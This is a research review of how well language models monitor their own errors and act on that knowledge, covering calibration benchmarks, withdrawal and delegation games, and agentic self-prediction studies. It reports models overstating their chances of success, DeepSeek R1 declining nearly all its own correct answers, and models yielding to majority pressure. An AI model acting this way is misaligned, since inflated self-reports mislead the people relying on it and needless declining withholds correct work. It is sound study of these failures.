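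Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence may be much more informative in some subjects than in others. Its AUROC was 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science. A user who checked only its low-confidence answers would catch errors in professional subjects but do no better than chance in natural science.

This difference is too large to be ordinary sampling noise, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the widest spread of the 33 models, and the most extreme case in a large group usually looks more extreme than it is. Most individual models' profiles are unreliable. Cacioli randomly split the questions in half and compared each model's pattern across the six groups between the halves. The typical correlation was only 0.16. Models' overall AUROCs were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves. The typical model made only about 20 errors per group, too few to identify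 the subjects in which its confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

Reliability estimates can look well calibrated even within one subject while being too high for some answers and too low for others. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used a separate predictor, already calibrated by topic, to estimate the reliability of the small model Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU questions. For computer security answers with estimates of 70–80%, the average estimate was 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. The percentages imply a sample of just 87 answers, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

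### Round numbers and rating scales

The scale affects what models report. On a scale from 0 to 100, the six main models that Dai and Wang tested each used only 15 to 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence in 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

Dai and Wang then repeated the questions, which included 1,000 from MMLU, with other scales. Here are their meta-d′ figures for three of the models.

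| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

The 0–20 scale performed best for every model, and Dai and Wang recommend it. However, the formula they give for meta-d′ is the one for type 2 d′, which is sensitive to how often a model gives high ratings. A new scale could easily change that frequency, so the advantage of the 0–20 scale needs confirming with AUROC.

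The preference for round numbers is better established. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range. Models seem to favour familiar numbers whatever the scale, so a model may report a confidence of 95 partly because the number is familiar.

### Token probability or stated confidence?

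Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or the token probability of its answer is the better guide to whether the answer is right. One reason is that the token probability depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured this effect in five small open models on four sets of questions, including some from MMLU. The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark the same, and changed only the prompt that came before the answer when they measured its token probability.

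| Confidence figure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |

When models gave free-text answers, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability under one prompt and a lower AUROC under the other. The average token probability rose from 15% to 73% between the two prompts. When the models chose among lettered options, as in MMLU, the prompt affected AUROC much less and never changed which measure was better.

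Stated confidence also had problems. When the researchers supplied the answers, models' confidence was only 6 percentage points higher for right answers than for plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted variant of the right answer with its standard form raised confidence by 11 points.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the timing of the confidence question matters. Suppose a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts. Before it starts, its confidence should be 60%. After an attempt, its confidence should be high if that attempt succeeded and low if it failed. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to report their confidence both before and after an attempt. They judged the first figure against the model's success rate over several attempts, as with P(IK),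 and the second against whether the answer it had just given was correct. On a set of mathematics problems, this roughly halved a small model's calibration error compared with the best method that used a single confidence figure.

Reasoning also changes what a token probability measures. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is very likely to be C, whether or not C is correct. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence.

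Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how step-by-step reasoning affected the confidence of seven older models on all 57 MMLU subjects. Reasoning raised the probability that models gave to their chosen letter, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. Expected calibration error rose for five of the models and fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On questions where reasoning had not changed the answer, it rose for all seven.

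Stated confidence can improve with reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons, some of which used MMLU-Pro. Greater accuracy does not fully explain this, because on one set of factual questions a reasoning model was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). The reasoning models' calibration also improved steadily as they worked through a question, and got worse when the researchers removed steps such as considering alternatives.

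The two studies tested different kinds of models as well as different kinds of confidence. Fu and colleagues prompted ordinary chat models to think step by step, and Yoon and colleagues found that such models' stated confidence did not reliably improve as they reasoned either. But for today's reasoning models, asking for confidence after the model has reasoned is more promising than the 2020 method of reading letter probabilities, which would be a poor choice even if every company supplied them.

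Multiple-choice options can also give a model a clue that its answer is wrong. Yoon and colleagues noticed that ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they tended to pick the closest option and state 85%. This raised the models' AUROC, but an open question wouldn't provide that clue.

### What a confidence rating leaves out

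Confidence ratings can measure how well a model monitors its answers in each subject if there are enough questions. MMLU may not have enough for the strongest models, because they make so few errors. A model that gets 95% right makes about 12 errors in 250 questions. Cacioli's humanities group has only 987 questions, so even using all of them would yield about 50 errors, some of them due to faults in the answer key.

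The rating also does not measure control, because the answer stands however confident the model is. For 20 of the 33 models, Cacioli compared AUROC on MMLU with AUROC on the earlier test in which models bet on their answers and chose whether to keep them. The rank correlation was 0.00. DeepSeek R1, which had withdrawn nearly all its answers in that test, had one of the higher AUROCs on MMLU, at 0.77. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the mismatch.

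Rating an exam answer also differs from predicting success on a real task, such as repairing a large program, where a model would have to judge its chances before starting a long series of steps. Kadavath and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the skill carries over. When they trained a model only on trivia, the AUROC of P(IK) was 0.86 on trivia but 0.69 on short programs.

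## How can a test tell monitoring from control?

To separate monitoring from control, a test has to record whether each answer is right, how confident the model is in it, and what the model does with it. Monitoring is good if confidence tracks correctness, and control is good if the model's choices follow its confidence. The MMLU experiments in the previous section recorded correctness and confidence but gave the model nothing to decide. Many newer tests give the model a choice but collect no confidence rating, so researchers infer what the model knows about itself from its choice. The design that records all three measures comes from research on human memory.

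### Deciding which answers should count

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) tried to explain how people such as court witnesses decide when to answer and when to say "I don't remember". In their model, a witness retrieves her best answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and gives it if the estimate reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be for her.

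In one experiment, 71 students first had to answer 60 general-knowledge questions, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then went through the same questions again and could skip any of them. Some students gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so their best strategy was to answer only when they were at least 50% confident. Others lost ten shekels for each wrong answer, which raised that threshold to 91%.

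Students who wrote their own answers, rather than picking from a list, got 47% right when they answered every question. When they could choose which questions to answer, 76% of their answers were right under the small penalty and 88% under the large one. But they also held back some right answers, so they answered only about 38% of all the questions correctly.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between two orderings, the students' confidence matched the correctness of their answers at 0.87 and their decisions to give an answer at 0.97. They thus relied on their confidence slightly more than its accuracy justified.

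In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently believe is Sydney.

| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when students had to answer | 28% | 12% |
| Right among the answers they chose to give | 75% | 21% |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
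| Match between confidence and giving the answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Monitoring broke down almost entirely on the deceptive questions, but control worked nearly as well as before. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because students still reached 63% by choosing what to answer on a set of ordinary and very hard questions that was as difficult overall as the deceptive set. Without the confidence ratings, an observer could not have told whether students chose badly on the deceptive questions because they misjudged their answers or because they ignored their own doubts.

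Psychologists have also analysed such choices with the type 2 signal detection theory described earlier. In *No Special K!*, Higham (2007) did this with SAT questions. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures*, calls the two approaches similar methods with a common goal.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

In April 2026 Cacioli adapted the method for language models in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery. It has 524 questions in six sets, each based on an established type of psychology experiment.

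| Set | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | Decide which of two objects shares a made-up name with a third |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judge a claim about the speed of light and rate confidence from 1 to 5 |
| Social cognition | 116 | Decide whether "Some students passed" is true if all 30 passed |
| Attention | 60 | Choose between two readings of an ambiguous passage |
| Executive function | 88 | Pick the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100 |
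| Seeking help | 72 | Choose to answer, take a hint or decline, when asked for the formula for water |

After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, then whether to bet that it is correct. Cacioli put every question once to each of 20 models, which made 10,480 trials. The main measure is

withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

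Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, withdrew 49.1% of its wrong answers and 17.5% of its right ones, according to the figures in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli's follow-up analysis of the same data. Its withdrawal difference of 31.6 points is one of the best in the battery, but a model with these rates can still lose more right answers than wrong ones for a modest gain in accuracy. If it got 88 of 100 questions right, it would withdraw about 6 of its 12 wrong answers and 15 of its 88 right ones, and 92% of the answers it kept would be right.

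The withdrawal difference measures monitoring and control together. A model scores zero if it has no information about its errors, or if it has that information but doesn't act on it. It can also score close to zero when its monitoring and control are both good. The battery's sample questions attach no gain or loss to keeping an answer, so the model must choose its own threshold. If it withdraws only answers it thinks are more likely wrong than right, and it gets more than 90% of the questions right, it will keep nearly every answer.

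The bets do not solve this, because a bet is a second choice rather than a confidence rating. Across the 20 models, the difference calculated from bets had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference calculated from withdrawals. The betting data may also be incomplete, because the published counts that combine the two choices cover only 355 of Haiku's 524 answers and include no withdrawals, even though Haiku withdrew almost half its wrong answers.

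### Three profiles

Cacioli sorted the models by how they used the option to withdraw.

| Profile | Rule | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | 5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Near-total withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | 1 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective withdrawal | Withdrawal difference of at least 15 points | 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The other six models fitted none of the profiles overall, and 12 of all 20 models changed profile from one set of questions to another. The cut-offs are conventions, and moving them by five points would reclassify nine or ten models. Zhipu's GLM-5 missed the selective group by 0.4 points.

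Gemini 3 Flash probably has more information about its errors than its choices show, since its confidence ratings on MMLU separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. The MMLU questions were different from the ones on which it made those choices, so this is not proof, but it favours monitoring without control over no monitoring.

DeepSeek R1's results are harder to interpret. It made no errors in four of the sets, so they have no withdrawal difference. *Before You Interpret the Profile* pools all six sets and reports that R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, and the published difference implies that it withdrew only about 8% of its wrong ones. This is the opposite of what monitoring should produce, but much of the gap may arise because questions that R1 declined were counted as wrong answers that it kept. Its wrong answers must all come from the metacognition and help-seeking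 sets, and it declined 98.6% of the questions in the help-seeking set.

R1 also shows how much training can change control, so a model's willingness to withdraw an answer evidently depends on much more than what it knows. DeepSeek V3.2, which has the same architecture as R1 but does not reason at length, withdrew only 9% of its right answers. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, by contrast, the reasoning version withdrew fewer answers than the ordinary 80-billion-parameter version, keeping 97% of its wrong answers compared with 78%.

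Six of the battery's learning questions are designed to mislead, like the question about Australia's capital. On these, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet on them all. As with the students, the fault is most likely in monitoring, since many of these models withdrew wrong answers elsewhere.

### How solid is the ranking?

The battery's best-known result is that the most accurate models were often not the most selective. The table shows six of the models, and both rankings exclude R1.

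| Model | Rank on accuracy | Rank on withdrawal difference | Withdrawal difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

The correlation between accuracy and withdrawal difference was +0.16, which fits better with little or no relationship between the two rankings than with Cacioli's description of them as "largely inverted". An inversion would make the correlation clearly negative. Cacioli also cites an early result from the four small models on trivia questions, but he later withdrew that result.

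Individual ranks are even less reliable, because accurate models give few wrong answers to study. GLM-5 got 87 of the 88 executive function questions right, and its overall figures imply that it kept its one wrong answer. Withdrawing that answer would have raised its difference on the set by 100 points and its average over the five sets by 20, moving it from ninth place to second.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was luckier, making two errors in the same set and withdrawing both, for a difference of 93 points. If it had kept one of those answers, its average would have fallen from 39.4 to 29.4 and its rank from first to fourth. Cacioli ran each question only once, so we don't know how often the models would make the same choice again.

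Pooling the answers from all the sets reduces this problem, because a set with one or two errors counts for less. When *Before You Interpret the Profile* pools the answers, Haiku comes first, GPT-5.4 falls from 27.9 points to 20.3, and GPT-5.4 nano rises from 5.1 to 14.5. The exact ranks are therefore less certain than the finding that Haiku monitors its answers better than some more accurate models.

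The effects are also small. Cacioli screened out four models whose choices seemed to carry no information, such as those that kept at least 95% of their wrong answers. Among the remaining 16, the average correlation between keeping an answer and being right was 0.18. A simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random also passed the screen, so passing is not evidence of monitoring.

Cacioli also used the battery to ask whether judging an answer afterwards and seeking help beforehand are separate skills. The weak correlation mentioned earlier is too uncertain to settle this, and the two skills are measured differently. The withdrawal difference measures how selective a model is, but the help-seeking measure only counts how often the model answers directly, so a model that asked for hints at random would appear to regulate itself. As with abstention, a fairer measure would require the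 model to answer every question without help first.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from that kind of baseline. It introduces two games that, like the animal research mentioned earlier, measure choices rather than self-reports. Models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own doubts, so they can produce convincing self-reports by imitation.

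The Delegate Game has three steps:

1. The model answers every question on its own. This provides the baseline.
2. The model sees a record of 50 other questions, with its own answers and whether a simulated teammate got each one right.
3. The model gets new questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

Suppose the teammate got 30 of the 50 right. The model should then answer a question itself only if its chance of being right is above 60%. The teammate's record sets this threshold, as the penalties did for the students in Haifa. The model never has to describe its confidence, but to play well it needs some information about its own chance of being right.

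Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The 17 models date from February 2024 to August 2025.

A model could play fairly well just by declining to answer questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore statistically removed the influence of features such as a question's topic, length and difficulty for people, then measured the remaining correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game. Many models showed a correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions.

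Newer and more capable models generally did better, but the newer models were mostly also the more capable ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of newness from that of capability. All of the models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

### What token probabilities add

A weak link between correctness and choice could mean that a model has poor information about its errors, or that it has good information but uses it poorly. Ackerman could investigate which for models whose token probabilities were available, by measuring the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is low if a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high if it spreads the probability evenly. Ackerman used entropy as Koriat and Goldsmith used confidence ratings.

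For monitoring, the models' probabilities predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75. For control, models tended to answer questions on which their baseline entropy was low and delegate those on which it was high. After Ackerman removed the influence of surface features, the correlation between entropy and delegation reached almost 0.5 for the best model, compared with a maximum of 0.3 between correctness and delegation. The correlation with correctness is therefore weak partly because the probabilities are a poor signal of correctness.

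A model cannot read its own token probabilities while it is deciding, because they come from the last step of the computation. Ackerman suggests that the probabilities and the decision both depend on some earlier signal inside the network, but correlations alone cannot prove this. Token probabilities are also a poor measure for models that reason before answering, as in the MMLU experiments.

Even the better models used the signal inefficiently. Nearly all of them delegated more to a stronger teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this reluctance, which may come from training, could explain why GPT-5 did poorly. Several models also misjudged the questions, delegating factual questions with numerical answers more often than others although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a higher team score than both its own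 baseline and the teammate's, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

The game still has an advantage over asking models how likely they are to get each question right. When Ackerman asked the same models this, their replies mostly followed the surface features more closely, and the entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did.

One possible flaw is that the model could answer or delegate in the same reply. A strong preference for one option might make it output that letter instead of the letter for delegating, without judging its chances of being right. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which selected models first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if they chose to. The link with entropy weakened but generally remained.

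### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, which is a different ability from judging whether the answer is right. The model answers a question. In a new conversation, it sees the same question with its earlier answer blanked out. It is told that this answer was wrong, even if it was right, and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

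Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman also tested them with a neutral message, which said that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. The score is the increase in the share of answers changed, from the neutral message to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% in the game, its score is (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 0.38.

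More recent and larger models again tended to do better, but even the best scored only about half the maximum. A model that picked one of the four options at random would give a different answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answers much less often. The models were also more likely to repeat an answer if they had been sure of it at baseline. Evidently, their usual answer still influenced them strongly even after they had read that it was wrong.

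Ackerman checked three ways a model could raise its score on the multiple-choice questions without predicting anything. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong. A model that picked implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second at baseline. A model that made its choices noisier would show higher entropy. Only three models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, raised their scores on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies could explain.

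These checks don't rule out the possibility that a model takes "incorrect" to mean that the most obvious answer is wrong. Such a model will also move to its second choice, without considering what it said before. Ruling this out would require questions on which the model's own answer differs from the one most other models give.

The two games favoured different models, which suggests that they measure different skills. xAI's Grok 3 gave mixed results even on the same questions. When it delegated short factual questions, it sometimes added the answer it would have given, which often matched its baseline answer. Yet in the Second Chance Game it avoided its baseline answers no more often than after the neutral message. Ackerman suggests that Grok 3 had access to the information but could not use it strategically. Alternatively, Grok 3 may simply have been answering the question again, which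 requires no self-knowledge.

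## Do models use self-knowledge when they choose and act?

Language models mostly act in line with the confidence they state, at least when they state it just before deciding. But that confidence is often far too high, so many of their decisions are poor. Models seem to make less use of what they can tell about their own limits when they aren't asked to state their confidence. Two benchmarks report such a gap between what models can tell about their limits and how they act, but the evidence is weaker than their headline results suggest.

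### Taking on paid work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task, then attempted it in a separate conversation. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were not consistently better on either measure. Overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise with capability only among Claude models, and most of these still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

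In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, which gives

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract or declines contracts at random earns nothing on average. One that judged its own ability perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

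The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. It already had some information about which tasks were too hard for it, but had been accepting too many contracts to profit from that information. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many as before and roughly broke even.

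Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided almost rationally, given their inflated estimates. For each model, they found a confidence cut-off that predicted nearly all its decisions, with contracts accepted above it and declined below it. But the model had to write its estimate and its decision in the same reply, which encourages consistency, so the result does not show that confidence guides a model's decisions when it isn't asked for an estimate.

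A further check, that each model's choices fit a utility function that rises with profit, could not have failed. The researchers calculated the utility u of each level of profit w from the cut-off p:

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any cut-off between 0 and 100%, if one extra dollar adds utility, so does the next.

The cut-offs were above 50%, although a cut-off of 50% would maximise average profit if the estimates were accurate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but a model that treated its own estimates as too high would behave the same way.

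### Estimates during a long task

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a bug in a real software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a single step is often neither right nor wrong, because many routes can lead to a solution. Asking about the eventual result therefore makes sense.

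Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. They tested ten models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only four had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step. The Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they solved but also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

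*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repair tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
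| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the two AUROC rows could be chance, but it is clear that seeing the finished repair did not help much. Estimates during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks Claude solved.

Telling the copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones. This improved calibration but did not help GPT tell good repairs from bad ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, which looks more like real scrutiny but could be chance.

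In the most recent comparison, the strongest model was the least overconfident, but much of its advantage may come from being better at the tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for the small model Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. But GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks, so it could not have overestimated by more than 27 points. Tmax-9B solved 55%, so it could have overestimated by as much as 45. Both overestimated by about half of the maximum possible.

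### MIRROR's combined tasks

These studies all asked models for an estimate. *MIRROR*, a benchmark from April 2026, also records what models do when nobody asks for one. It covers 16 models from eight developers and about 250,000 evaluation instances. Most are open models such as Llama 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading closed model. Eight experiments test four levels of ability: knowing one's strong and weak subjects, carrying that knowledge over to other subjects, predicting results on tasks that combine subjects, and adjusting one's behaviour.

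For the combined tasks, a model states how confident it is that it will succeed at, say, a problem that needs both arithmetic and social understanding. The compositional calibration error is the average, over all such tasks, of

|confidence − accuracy| on the combined task − |confidence − accuracy| on its main subject alone

A model that is off by 10 points on arithmetic and by 60 on the combined task has an error of 0.5. In the larger version of the experiment, errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.76, so every model predicted its combined results much less accurately than its results in one subject.

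Some of the reported error could come from the scoring, because the formula scores each combined task separately. If success on a task counts as 1 and failure as 0, a model that correctly gives itself a 50% chance is off by 0.5 every time.

### Does an outside constraint beat self-knowledge?

*MIRROR*'s best-known figures come from tasks with two parts, each from a different subject. For each part, the model can answer alone, use a tool or hand the part over. The benchmark counts roughly the half of the subjects in which a model did worst earlier as its weak subjects. The confident failure rate is

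weak-subject parts the model attempted alone and got wrong / all weak-subject parts

Despite its name, this measure does not use a confidence rating. The researchers compared four conditions. The last two columns below cover 11 of the 16 models, and the final column is calculated from the published averages.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts passed on | Right among parts the model answered alone |
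|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 10% | 36% |
| Model sees its own calibration scores | 0.605 | 15% | 37% |
| Model also gets instructions on using them | 0.514 | 24% | 38% |
| Outside program decides | 0.143 | 54% | 46% |

Showing models their own scores made no significant difference. In the last condition, a program decided instead of the model and passed on parts in the model's weak subjects. *MIRROR* concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring, and that the way to make AI systems safer is through outside constraints, not better self-knowledge.

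The fall from 0.600 to 0.143 is poor evidence for this. The rate counts only failures in weak subjects, and the program passes on parts from those subjects, so the rate has to fall however well the model would have done. A program that never let the model answer would have a rate of zero, the best possible result. Instructions also reduced the rate significantly, although the paper's abstract describes the constraint as the only thing that worked.

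The last column is a fairer test, because passing on parts at random would leave it at about 36%. The program raised it to 46%, a real but much smaller improvement. *MIRROR* also reports that the model and its helper together solved 75% of parts, up from 43%, assuming the helper is always right. Passing on the same number of parts at random to such a helper would have raised the share to about 71%.

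The program gained so little because models did only slightly worse in their weak subjects than overall. When given no information, they attempted and failed 60% of the parts in their weak subjects and about 57% of all parts. These averages cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. If it is right, the scores were little help in predicting which parts a model would get wrong, so a model that ignored them was not neglecting good information.

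*MIRROR* also tried passing on the parts in which models were least confident. Passing on 48% of parts halved the confident failure rate, but passing on 48% at random would have done nearly as well. The confidence signal was evidently weak on these tasks, so poor monitoring could explain the failures just as well as poor control does.

Failed requests to models left 28% of this experiment's records without a result, which adds to the doubt. If those records are counted as wrong answers, the reduction in confident failures shrinks from 73% to 56%. Under less favourable assumptions, it could be as small as 12%.

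An outside constraint can still be the right choice if a company has a reliable record of the model's weak subjects and someone competent to take over. But choosing which parts to hand over requires good information about where the model fails, either from a record or from the model itself. Better self-knowledge would therefore make such a constraint more useful.

### Evidence from tools and dead ends

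Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for this gap in four small open models. Each model tried every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models' decisions to use a tool or not failed to match whether one was necessary on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions.

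To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. In most of the mismatches, the classifier predicted correctly whether the tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. This is more direct evidence than MIRROR's, though a classifier trained on a model's results may pick up information that the model cannot use. The mismatches also differ in seriousness. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator for sums it could do unaided, which is not clearly a mistake. Llama 3.2 3B made a clear mistake on 39% of the problems, where it needed the calculator but did not use it.

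Sometimes a model fails to act on what it has learned because it has no suitable way to do so. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with obstacles they could not remove. The agents found evidence early on that they were blocked, but kept working. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol made another 10 to 11 tool calls on average after finding it. When they were given a tool for handing the problem to someone else, they made only 1.6 to 4.2. However, with the tool, Terra sometimes gave up on faults that would have cleared after two failed calls, and its success rate on such faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

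Researchers also use "knowing-doing gap" for failures to use facts about a task. These differ from failures to use self-knowledge, because a model with perfect knowledge of its own limits could still make them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that models in simple grid worlds often represented useful information more reliably than they acted on it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) traces such failures to several causes, including irrelevant cues and an inability to combine facts.

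### MEDLEY-BENCH and social pressure

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested how 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, revise their views. The benchmark has 130 cases in medicine, computing and statistics. A model first analyses a case alone and rates its confidence in five claims. It then reviews its analysis with a checklist. Finally, it sees the views of eight other models and a summary of the majority position, and can revise again. Comparing the last two steps separates the effect of seeing other views from the effect of a second look.

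Other language models mark the responses on ten qualities, which the researchers group into four abilities: monitoring, control, evaluation (judging the quality of reasoning) and self-regulation. Models that did well on one ability usually did well on all of them, and a single general factor explained 80% of the variation between models. To find each model's relative strengths, the researchers therefore subtracted its average mark across the ten qualities from its mark for each ability. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were +6.6 for monitoring, +1.7 for control, −2.1 for evaluation and −5.9 for self-regulation.

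Abtahi and colleagues report that evaluation was the weakest ability in all 35 models and infer a systematic gap between knowing and doing. But in their own figures, self-regulation was weaker than evaluation in both Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluation was below average in every model, but that would also happen if the markers graded it more strictly than the other abilities. Being poor at judging reasoning is also a weakness in knowing, so it isn't evidence that a model knows better than it acts.

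They also argue that evaluation improves with model size while control does not. The scores for OpenAI's models, from smallest to most capable, do not support this.

| Model | Evaluation | Control | Quality of written reasoning | Social robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 55.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 58.6 |
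| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 70.6 | 57.2 |

Control rose by 20 points and evaluation by 21. Both also rose in Google's Gemma family, then fell in the newest model. The last two columns show a more convincing gap. The more capable models wrote better about their reasoning, but their social robustness did not improve. That score depends mainly on fixed rules about how a model's confidence changes, so polished writing affects it less.

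### Self-knowledge or deference?

A model that changes its answer under pressure may be deferring to the majority, or it may have good reason to change. Suppose it is 70% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and six of eight independent advisers, each right 60% of the time, disagree with it. Its answer now has about a 32% chance of being right, so it should switch. If it had been 95% sure, the chance would still be about 79%, and it should keep its answer. Self-knowledge matters because the right response depends on how reliable the first answer was. Advisers that share training data and errors would deserve less weight.

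*MEDLEY-BENCH* can't reliably separate these cases. On its main measure of social robustness, a model scores between 0.6 and 1 for moving towards a majority view that the researchers count as correct, and 0.3 for holding its position under strong pressure. A model that always follows the majority therefore scores well whenever the majority is right. In the private review, models revised 96% of their claims with the checklist and 37% without it, which looks more like compliance than the discovery of specific errors.

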